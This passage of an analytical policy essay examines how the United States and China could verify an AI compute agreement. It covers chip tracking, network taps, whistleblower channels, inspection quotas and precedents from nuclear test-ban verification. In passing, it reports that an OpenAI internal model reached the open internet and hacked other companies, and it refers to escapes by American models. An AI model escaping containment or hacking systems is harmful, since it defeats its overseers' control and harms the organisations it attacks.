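- developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency
- better methods quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve
- militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work
- future treaties have to cover even that secret work in detail

An agreement covering only the size of training runs would be easier to verify than the study assumes, at least if the two governments exempted some military computing. But the five years in the table count only years of serious effort, so that period would end after 2030 if governments spend little on the work.

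Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts about how to check work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They describe six layers of verification: features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, protection and rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that any one layer could verify an agreement alone if it were fully developed, and that the layers are largely independent. If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87.5 per cent. The layers may be less independent in practice, because one operator could falsify a log, set the power calibration and prepare staff for their interviews.

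Governments would need relatively little preparation to use the three layers that rely on people, though Baker and colleagues cannot say how well these would work against a state that suppresses informants. They expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on missing pieces such as sealed clusters that both sides can guard, enclosures that show tampering, and tests that detect data designed to pass a partial re-run.

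### What engineers have built since

Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 researchers and company representatives at a workshop in Berkeley largely agreed on a first system to build. It combines devices that operators can add to existing data centres with a sealed cluster whose output is tightly restricted. Amodo is now testing this design on a rack of Nvidia H200s, using network taps and a method of re-running answers that allows for small rounding differences. The company is also working on power analysis and memory wiping. It hosts the H200 that Kimpson used, so his data is one published result of its work.

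Lucid Computing's testbed uses racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. Outside attackers control the tests, so the testbed is a better trial of security than a company demonstration.

A small pilot can still be useful. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* suggests that one server, one recording device and one checking server would represent a larger system fairly well, and that building the recording device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The paper's own evidence is much more limited, because its simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built similar filtering equipment that works at the higher speed, though not for use between rivals.

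A pilot that checks answers sent to customers also reveals little about training. A request and its answer pass through a few cables at the edge of a cluster, but training sends enormous amounts of data between the chips. To check training, inspectors would have to put the whole cluster inside one monitored boundary or tap its internal links. Amodo is investigating whether simple glass splitters can work at the speed of those links. If they can't, the first system ready for use may be able to confirm that a site serves an approved model but not that a training run was the size its developer reported.

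### Whose hardware to trust

China's 2025 dispute with Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip shows how hard it would be to base an agreement on one country's chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July, asked for an explanation and supporting documents, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. A Chinese engineer who doubts Nvidia's denial has little reason to trust a signed statement from the company's chip about what an American data centre is running.

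The Chip Security Act, one of the tracking proposals, had reached Congress that May. It would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the US government if they suspect a prohibited user has them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted site audits, certificates from American companies, or a check in which a trusted server contacts the chip. The server can time the chip's reply to limit how far away it could be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, there and back, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away.

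The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Support grew in November after press reports linked Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy, an allegation Beijing called unfounded. On 11 November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the act, but two days later Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reported that senators were still considering it. Congress had not settled the matter by 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

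The technical objections to tracking have weakened. In March the American semiconductor industry's trade association called a bill's tracking requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, but it has since said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology.

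Tracking under the act would reveal where a chip is but could not switch it off. However, Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Chinese officials would probably see that as the remote control they suspected in 2025. Tracking could help both governments check declared chip counts, but the act would give the data only to American companies and the US government. Attestation has a similar imbalance because American companies designed most of the advanced chips in both countries. China would usually have to rely on American signatures, while the United States would have to rely on Huawei's for many Chinese sites.

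The working draft *A system overview* advises against having the two governments design one chip together and inspect it thoroughly. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip's materials during manufacture without adding any components, and that even an electron microscope is nearly useless for finding the change.

The draft and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* instead let each side rely on its own electronics. The inspecting state supplies the device in the recording equipment that calculates the hashes. The host supplies a second device that passes them on at fixed times, so that the first cannot send a coded message through its timing. Splitters give each side a copy of what the other's device sends. When the equipment needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and they combine the two so that neither can choose the result. The only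 parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones such as the splitters, which are little more than fused glass and which either side can examine in a laboratory.

The working draft applies the same idea to the sealed cluster. The host, the inspecting state and a third party each supply a set of computers with different chips and software. All three sets re-run the sample, and a result leaves the cluster only if they agree. None of the three parties has to build a frontier AI chip, because a small, simple computer can send the question to an untrusted fast chip without revealing the recorded answer, and then compare the two answers itself.

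This arrangement avoids the H20 problem but creates another for the host. To check an American model, a computer built in China would have to process the model's weights inside an American data centre. The host would rely on guards, shielding and one-way cables to keep the weights from getting out, and the draft concedes that practically no leak to the inspecting state would be tolerable. The risk grows with each new site. One shared cluster would be easier to guard, but operators would have to send it encrypted copies of their most valuable data.

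The arrangement also requires China to build its part. Cankaya reports that the participants in Berkeley found almost no community in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties, although Chinese scholars have since co-written the paper by Shih and colleagues. If American engineers supplied all the taps and computers, China would have the same reason to be suspicious as it had with the H20. A useful first step would be for a Chinese laboratory to build its own recording device from the published design and connect it to the same test cable as an American one. The two devices should produce identical hashes, and each team could then try to make the other's device leak.

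## Openness of the two political systems

The United States and China would not know equally much about each other even if each had a verification device that the other could not fool. A Chinese analyst can read American court records, company reports and newspapers that compete to publish secrets, while an American analyst gets much less from the Chinese equivalents. An American negotiator could therefore object that equal inspection rules would favor China, which would get the inspectors' findings plus whatever it learned from open American sources, while the United States would get little beyond the findings.

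### Who could expose a violation

If an American company carried out an undeclared training run above the reference agreement's threshold, with the government's quiet approval, several kinds of people and records might reveal it.

| Source | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Private outlets publish leaks, including classified ones | The Communist Party controls political news, though business reporters have more room |
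| Courts | Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents | Courts answer to the Party and have published fewer judgments since about 2021 |
| Company filings | Listed companies report spending and large customers, and shareholders can sue over false figures | Listed companies also report, under regulators who answer to the Party |
| Legislature | Committees call witnesses, and the party out of power gains from a scandal | The National People's Congress does not investigate the leadership |
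| Local permits | Residents fight over new data centres in public | Local governments publish some approvals and tenders |
| Employees | Some speak out, with partial legal protection | Few speak out, and reporting abroad can count as espionage |

A new site would be hard to hide in the United States. According to IFP, at least dozens of data centre projects were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, and such disputes tend to put a site's size and power supply on the public record. Employees might also talk. California's law protects those who reasonably believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would strengthen these protections but has not passed.

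However, these sources can be slow. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001, with help from telephone companies, and the public learned the full scale only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Even if a secret had a 50 per cent chance of leaking within a year, the chance that it would leak during a 100-day training run would be only about 17 per cent. The prospect of a later leak can still deter a government, but the leak would come too late to warn the other side. Companies also do not have to report everything. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies.

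Outsiders also learn a fair amount about China. C4ADS used Chinese government records to trace restricted chips, and the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If that is correct, American officials learned, without any agreement, where a leading Chinese model was trained.

### Chinese laws on passing information abroad

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) notes that the ban also binds multinational companies operating in China. The article does not mention international inspectors, and they might not count as either kind of body. The text adopted by the National People's Congress also refers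 to treaties and to "the principles of equality and reciprocity", so an agreement could make it lawful to share the data.

The anti-espionage law is broader. Since July 2023, Article 4(3) of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) has covered stealing or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence and "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency, warned that the law leaves its terms undefined and creates legal risks for journalists, academics and researchers. The agency has reason to stress such risks, but the law's wording is broad enough to worry an engineer considering whether to tell a foreigner about an undeclared cluster.

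The National People's Congress' revised *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) took effect on 1 May 2024. Article 2 defines state secrets as matters that have "a vital bearing on national security and interests" and are identified through legal procedures. Officials could presumably apply that definition to a training run.

Lawyers disagree about how much the new Article 64 adds. It requires protection for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would cause harm if disclosed. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* finds the category poorly defined. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* says that it applies mainly to government bodies and has been in the civil service law since 2005. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised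 Law Takes Effect* also expects the revision to affect mainly government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. That group could include a laboratory that works for the military. Zhang's *China to tighten its state secrets law in biggest revision* describes a draft of the revision that would have barred state employees with classified access from travelling abroad without approval, including for a period after they left the job.

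Beijing can still admit inspectors and approve what they take home. The laws mainly deter disclosures the government has not approved, including any that would reveal a violation it had ordered.

### What developers publish

Chinese developers partly make up for this with their technical papers. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the usual rule of thumb, anyone can estimate the training compute:

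6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours. Dividing the compute by that time gives roughly 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, a plausible speed for the Nvidia H800s it said it used. The two figures are therefore consistent, although both come from the company.

Leading American companies used to publish this kind of detail. According to IFP, OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training method and data in 2020, and Google published detailed research in 2022 on how compute, data and model design affect capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are now among the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

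*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Part of the fall reflects stricter criteria and a different set of companies, so individual cases are better evidence of growing secrecy. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

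American companies scored higher on average than Chinese companies in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), mainly because they disclosed more about how people use their models and who oversees them. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, both below average. But both earned some points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, while OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI earned none. For an agreement about compute, those details matter more than a company's total score.

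Energy records could have provided another check, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, that disclose none of the key information on environmental impact. The US government also keeps its new cyber benchmark classified, so China cannot learn from American newspapers exactly how the strongest models performed on it.

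Technical papers describe only the models that a company has chosen to reveal. Reporters and employees are more likely to expose a training run that a company has left out, but China restricts both groups much more tightly than the United States does.

### Do closed states cheat more?

The Soviet Union is the strongest evidence that a closed state can hide a large treaty violation. After it joined the ban on biological weapons in the 1970s, it secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but got their first detailed inside account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

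Democracies have cheated too, and press exposure has not always stopped them. In the 1920s German governments evaded the Treaty of Versailles by training pilots and testing tanks in the Soviet Union. The Manchester Guardian exposed part of this cooperation in 1926, but it continued until 1933. In 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison over an article about secret military aviation.

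Statistical research gives the claim some support. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that non-democratic states were more likely to break alliance commitments in wartime, but so were major powers and states whose power or domestic politics had changed since they signed. In 2014 Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks found that dictatorships dominated by one person were especially likely to pursue nuclear weapons, while other dictatorships were not clearly different from democracies. Neither study measured secret cheating on arms control. A study that tried to would miss violations that nobody discovered, and closed states are better able to hide their violations.

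The evidence that closed states can hide a violation for longer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more inclined to commit one. This matters for the inspection rules because openness makes discovery more likely but may not reduce the temptation to cheat.

Beijing, by contrast, worries that Washington will openly abandon the agreement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese officials had already learned to doubt American signatures when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* describes the Chinese as inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and says that the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions took more than a year to negotiate. If the United States withdrew, China would learn of it at once from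 the news, but American inspectors would still know what they had already seen.

### Equal rights or equal confidence

Some simple arithmetic shows what the American objection would require. Suppose each government wants an 80 per cent chance of discovering a violation. Press reports, leaks and spying give China a 50 per cent chance of discovering an American one, but give the United States only a 20 per cent chance of discovering a Chinese one. Each inspection adds an independent 10 per cent chance. After *n* inspections, the total chance is

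1 − (1 − outside chance) × 0.9ⁿ

China would need to conduct nine inspections in the United States, and the United States would need to conduct 14 in China. An American negotiator could conclude that China must accept five more visits than the United States, or more thorough ones, to give the same assurance.

China would probably reject that conclusion, because it resembles the two classes of member that China disliked in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Meier and Staack think China will accept limits only if the United States faces similar ones, which suggests that equal rights are the only realistic basis for an agreement. Chinese negotiators could also dispute the 20 per cent figure. In the test-ban talks, China complained that American satellites and spies saw more than its own. IFP now wants American intelligence agencies to target Chinese regulators, laboratory executives and computer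 systems. If the agencies succeed, they may learn more about a secret Chinese run than China could learn about an American one from newspapers. Neither government is likely to disclose how good its spies are, so the two could not agree on the figures.

Closed countries also have more to lose from each inspection. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspection does not harm security if the other side's intelligence services already know everything it might accidentally expose. American chip counts are already fairly well known, so confirming them would harm the United States less than confirming Chinese counts would harm China, though American companies' model weights and training methods remain secret.

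### Possible remedies

**Equal quotas** would work in the example if both countries accepted 14 visits a year. Both governments would then have at least an 80 per cent chance of discovery, and neither would have a lower status. But the United States would host five more visits than China strictly needed. Each extra visit would give Chinese inspectors another look at a private company's site, so Congress and the companies would object.

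Equal numbers of visits might also favour the United States. If the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents and China has two million, in sites of 100,000 each, 14 visits, each to a different site, would cover 10 per cent of American sites but 70 per cent of Chinese ones. China might therefore ask for quotas in proportion to each country's computing power. The United States would then host seven times as many visits as China.

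**Equal confidence** would let each side use different checks until both were equally sure. China might prefer to account for more of its chips than admit more people. The Oxford group notes that computing power is finite, so the more of it a country accounts for, the less it can have left for hidden work. If China accounted for 98 per cent of a known stock and the United States for 90 per cent, China would offer more assurance without hosting more visits. But China would have to reveal where nearly all its chips were, including smuggled ones, and its domestic production makes the total uncertain. Either government could also keep saying that it was not yet satisfied.

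**Protected reporting channels** would give employees a legal way to tell an international body about a violation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify what developers do. Scher and colleagues would also rely on it. For nuclear disarmament, the physicist Joseph Rotblat similarly proposed national laws that would make reporting a violation a citizen's right and duty.

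In China, a channel for staff to report secret training runs confidentially would need an explicit exception to the espionage and secrecy laws, and staff would have to believe that the security services would respect it. Few people may know about a secret training run, so investigators could identify an anonymous source by elimination. Chinese officials took part in the interviews under the 2022 audit protocol, but staff could not report confidentially with officials present.

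American law would also have to change. The Espionage Act punishes people who pass defence secrets to a foreign government, and existing protections for intelligence employees cover reports to inspectors general and Congress. The FBI would suspect a body with Chinese staff of recruiting spies, and Chinese security officials would suspect its American staff of the same.

Even a well-designed channel for staff to report violations could widen the gap in openness between the two countries, because staff in China may be more afraid to use it. If 500 people know about a secret training run and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 39 per cent. If fear makes each person ten times less likely to report, it falls to about 5 per cent. Before relying on such reports, the two governments could see whether China would let inspectors interview randomly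 chosen data centre staff without an official in the room. Both countries would promise their staff immunity in writing.

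## Arrangements both might accept, and their place in founding an agency

Negotiators would trade these checks against one another. A government that let inspectors question its data centre staff, for example, would want a comparable concession in return. The four packages below are ordered from least to most demanding, and each includes everything in the one above it.

| Package | What the US would expose | What China would expose | Closest precedent | Technical readiness |
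|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices and exchange of test methods | Failures at its leading laboratories | Failures, and how well it can test models | Military talks on encounters at sea and in the air | Ready now |
| Declarations without inspection | Companies' training plans | Smuggled and rented chips, and how few it has | Declarations about biological laboratories | Ready once each country has a reporting rule |
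| Declarations plus monitoring at a few sites | Work patterns there, and some risk to model weights | Work patterns there, and the origin of the chips | Monitors at one missile plant in each country | Good enough for a trial |
| Routine and challenge inspection | Any large site, including those with military customers | The same, and perhaps its full chip stock | Chemical Weapons Convention | Good for counting chips, poor for checking their work |

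### What each package would bring

Incident notices would mainly save time. In September, American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the incident channel promised in September was not yet working in mid-November, and that most contact was still between senior officials.

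China may gain more from the notices, because the best-known escapes involved American models. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American laboratory more than one from a Chinese one. The United States would learn how Chinese agencies test models, something it knows little about.

The two militaries already discuss close encounters between their ships and aircraft under a 1998 agreement. In Shanghai in November, they reviewed how they had applied their rules for such encounters over the past year and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes adapting this format for AI and adding company representatives and a review after each incident.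 But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A channel for AI incidents could likewise close during the kind of crisis it was meant for.

The likely objection is that notices prove nothing, since each side chooses what to report. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings accepts such choice as a starting point and proposes "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, says in the same article that arms control is the wrong frame for now, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need. A few years of notices would supply some of that data.

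Declarations would give both governments warning of large training runs. They would also give each government's spies a specific statement to test, so a false declaration would be riskier than silence. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. Its members have exchanged declarations about their laboratories since 1987, without inspections, but for most of that time fewer than half of them filed, and the Soviet Union filed while running its secret weapons programme. If the declarations also covered chips, Washington would suspect that some were missing, and Beijing would fear tighter export controls. Declaring only training runs would ease both worries but leave each side guessing at the other's spare computing capacity.

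Monitoring a few sites would test the instruments more than compliance. Suppose each country offered three commercial sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents. By the earlier estimates, these sites would hold about 15 per cent of the computing power in China and 2 per cent of that in the United States. The missile monitors at Magna and Votkinsk had an easier task, because each watched a plant that had made the banned missiles or their motors. American critics would say China had picked sites where it had nothing to hide, and Chinese critics would say the American device was meant for spying. Both countries could still learn whether the equipment worked and whether it leaked information.

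Only full inspection offers a way to look at undeclared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification systems have, as far as is known, had no major failures and caught the few serious violations attempted. Weaker earlier systems failed, most notably the international inspections that concentrated on declared nuclear plants. But American companies would resist full inspection, Congress would probably demand a national security exception, and China would suspect that American intelligence was choosing which sites to inspect.

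Asia Society predicts a layered arrangement, rather than a single treaty or a purely technical exchange, and expects it to take at least one to two years to emerge. It would combine technical channels, political oversight and narrow measures that start with cybersecurity and biological misuse. This is closest to the lightest package, but it would not rule out a trial at one site in each country.

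### Measuring each other's bombs

The two countries could begin that kind of trial before agreeing on a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, in 1974. They had to agree on verification before they could ratify it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. That December the two governments agreed to compare their verification methods on real explosions.

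The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing shows the size of the explosion. The method requires foreigners at the test site. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) says Washington hoped to give Moscow the information it needed to accept CORRTEX for routine use.

The foreign ministers signed the agreement for the experiment on 30 May 1988. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August and the Soviet one, near Semipalatinsk, in September, about nine months after the summit that approved the idea. The treaty took effect in 1990. Veterans quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* say that comparing the methods made a verification protocol possible, and that thousands of scientists on both sides later worked together. The political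 goodwill did not last as long, and neither government marked the thirtieth anniversary in 2018.

Amodo cites the experiment as a model for AI. In an AI version, each country could train a model of known size while the other's engineers measured the run with their own instruments. Comparing the measurements with the known size would show how much error an agreement has to allow for. If an instrument is accurate only to within a factor of two, a run measured at 10²⁶ FLOP could have used anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. If it is accurate to within a factor of 1.3, the range narrows to 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶, and far fewer runs near the threshold would cause a dispute.

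However, some political agreement came before the experiment. The two governments had settled the 150-kiloton limit 14 years earlier, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise had already improved relations. Agreeing on a limit first would suit Beijing, which wants verification tied to a specific rule. It would also require choosing a compute threshold, at least provisionally, before an AI verification experiment.

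### Twenty years of earthquakes

The Group of Scientific Experts started much earlier in the process. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the idea to two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, who had concluded in 1973 that occasional expert meetings would achieve little. In July 1976 the disarmament committee in Geneva set up an ad hoc group to specify a worldwide system for detecting underground nuclear tests. A Chinese expert was attending by 1986, and the group worked under successive mandates until its last meeting in August 1996.

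The group ran three global trials. In the first, in 1984, stations mostly sent short summaries of each tremor, such as its arrival time and strength, over weather services' communication lines. The 1991 trial added the full recordings, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed the results. The third ran from 1995 to 2000 with a single prototype centre in Virginia. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre catalogued 99,212 events.

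Negotiations on a complete test ban opened only in January 1994, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), and negotiators had instructions to take the group's work into account. The negotiations finished in 1996. The test-ban organisation in Vienna took over the Virginia centre's software in stages, ending in 2002, and many of the group's members joined its staff or its committees.

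The experts had a large advantage over AI engineers because they practised mostly on natural earthquakes, which nobody owns and which contain no secrets. Developers of open-weight models could supply the nearest substitute by repeating a training run whose code and data they had already published. Daley notes that the experts also worked within existing arms control institutions. For AI, he wants short cycles of tests, which might begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. The tests would use threats agreed in advance, disclosed funding and independent repetition, to make it harder for critics to invent a new technical objection each time a deal came close.

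Researchers have proposed joint work of this kind since 2025. Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to research together. Shih and colleagues considered how the two countries could develop such methods that both would trust. The Center for American Progress proposes a standing working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations. It suggests the group explore a Chinese idea, "joint testing and possible regulation" of dangerous capabilities.

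The idea of joint testing appeared in late August or early September in a post by China's state broadcaster, and the post also insisted that any rules must bind American companies. This is probably a bargaining position, but it does include joint testing among the Chinese side's proposals. The two countries also have research contacts to build on. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize essay, argues that joint research on AI governance grew during Trump's second term while policy cooperation broke down.

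### What a founding text must settle

An agency would have to settle questions that a joint experiment can leave open, such as who the inspectors are. Under the American and Soviet missile treaties, each country sent its own inspectors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency uses an international staff. A government is more likely to believe its own engineers than an international staff, but the country being inspected is also more likely to regard those engineers as spies.

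Third-country inspectors would reduce the fear of spying, but it would be hard to find any that both founders considered neutral. In November, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel and three other countries joined the United States in a declaration on AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA. China, whose companies would be the main suspects, objects to such groupings. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international staff carry out challenge inspections, and the accusing country may send an observer if the host agrees. An AI agency could make a similar compromise by having third-country staff take the readings while an engineer from each founder checked the instruments.

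The text must also say who sees the raw data. Every member of the test-ban treaty can get the recordings from the treaty's stations, so any government can repeat the analysis. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps most inspection data confidential and reports its conclusions. Raw records from an AI cluster would be much more revealing than a seismogram, but a government would not accept an accusation based on a secret analysis. It could help to adopt the seismic experts' two levels of data, with both governments routinely receiving short summaries and the full records staying sealed at the site until a specific dispute required them. Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel could assess the most sensitive evidence and publish its conclusions and margin of error without revealing its methods.

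Decisions on challenge inspections are harder in an agency with two dominant members. If both must approve an inspection, as in the MIRI draft, the one under suspicion can block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. In the test-ban talks, China fought to make inspections much harder to approve, and it would probably do so again. A quota would avoid the vote. The INF treaty gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, though only at sites on an agreed list. If each government could demand two or three inspections a year at unlisted sites, with no right of refusal, it could follow its strongest suspicions without being able to search the other's whole industry.

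Speed matters as much as the voting rule. Suppose a satellite picture raises suspicion on day 40 of a 100-day training run. If the host has ten days to explain, the council takes 30 to decide, and inspectors need 20 to arrive and take measurements, they would finish on day 100, when the run ends. Daley points out that discovering a model after its owner has copied it provides information but no warning. The agency could order the operator to pause the run during the inquiry. At two dollars per chip-hour, idling 35,000 chips for 20 days would cost about $34 million, so the agreement would have to discourage false accusations, perhaps by making the accuser pay.

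The founders would also have to agree in advance on how to respond to a proven breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a country to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can both veto action there. Daley proposes graduated responses, such as tighter inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Suspending market access may have little effect between two countries that already restrict each other's technology. The simplest remaining penalty is to release the injured side from its own obligations, but that would also end the protection the agreement was supposed to provide.

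### Verification first, or the agency first?

The best reason to agree on verification before founding an agency is that the founders may never add it later. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and still has no inspection system. Once an AI agency existed, any new power for the agency would need the consent of the countries it constrained, and whichever country was ahead in AI would have the least reason to agree. The agency's existence might also reassure people more than it should. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

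Baker's history supports founding the agency first. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. A modest system creates legal authority and precedents, and lets governments find out at little risk whether inspections are as harmful as they fear. If a serious incident then made leaders willing to do more, an agency with trained staff could expand quickly. Waiting for complete verification can also delay an agreement for years, as it did with the threshold treaty, which entered into force 16 years after it was signed.

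The test-ban organisation is an imperfect precedent for this order. According to NTI, its Preparatory Commission is building a verification system for a treaty that is not yet in force, but governments had already written the inspection rules into that treaty. The expansion of international nuclear inspections is also an imperfect parallel, because the new powers applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. The missile treaties are closer, because two rivals gradually accepted more inspection of themselves, but they did so by negotiating new treaties without an agency.

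Starting small is easier to justify if the founding text sets out the next step. The agency could begin by handling incident notices and running joint experiments. The text would commit both founders to monitoring at declared sites once an instrument had passed an agreed test, for example by measuring ten known training runs to within 30 per cent. Either founder could still withdraw, but one that refused to go on after a successful test would be visibly breaking its promise.

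### Who can commit the state?

The agency would also need counterparts in each government who understand the tests and can act on them. Asia Society finds that neither government has them, and calls this an *expertise-authority gap*. The people who know how to evaluate frontier models are not the officials with the power to commit the state.

In Washington, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models but cannot regulate them or block a release. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the talks with China, though his department has little background in AI and he has only a small staff for the work. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but as a spy agency it is an awkward choice for early talks with Beijing.

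China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is CnAISDA, a network of universities, laboratories and research institutes formed in February 2025. The network does not test models itself, but several of its members do. One of those, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is under American trade restrictions. The Foreign Ministry can speak for China abroad but cannot direct the security services, the military or the economic planners. The Cyberspace Administration has real power over public AI services, and it answers to a Party commission whose members include Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest aides. Asia Society warns that the Chinese officials in negotiations may not control the institutions that matter most.

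The gap could stall even the lightest package. Suppose CAISI and a Shanghai laboratory agreed that a model was dangerous. CAISI could not order an American company to withdraw it, and the laboratory could not order a Chinese ministry to act. The channel that followed the 2024 Geneva talks had the opposite problem. Diplomats and White House staff ran it without support from the technical institutions, and it did not continue after the change of administration.

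In 1988, by contrast, the scientists worked for state weapons laboratories and advised the diplomats directly, and the foreign ministers signed the plan for the experiment. Asia Society hopes that the dialogue will push Beijing to give a few of CnAISDA's members real authority, and it wants a White House official who can connect American agencies with the companies. Before founding an agency, the two governments could each name one technical body to sign the results of a joint test and one senior official who must respond to those results within a fixed time.
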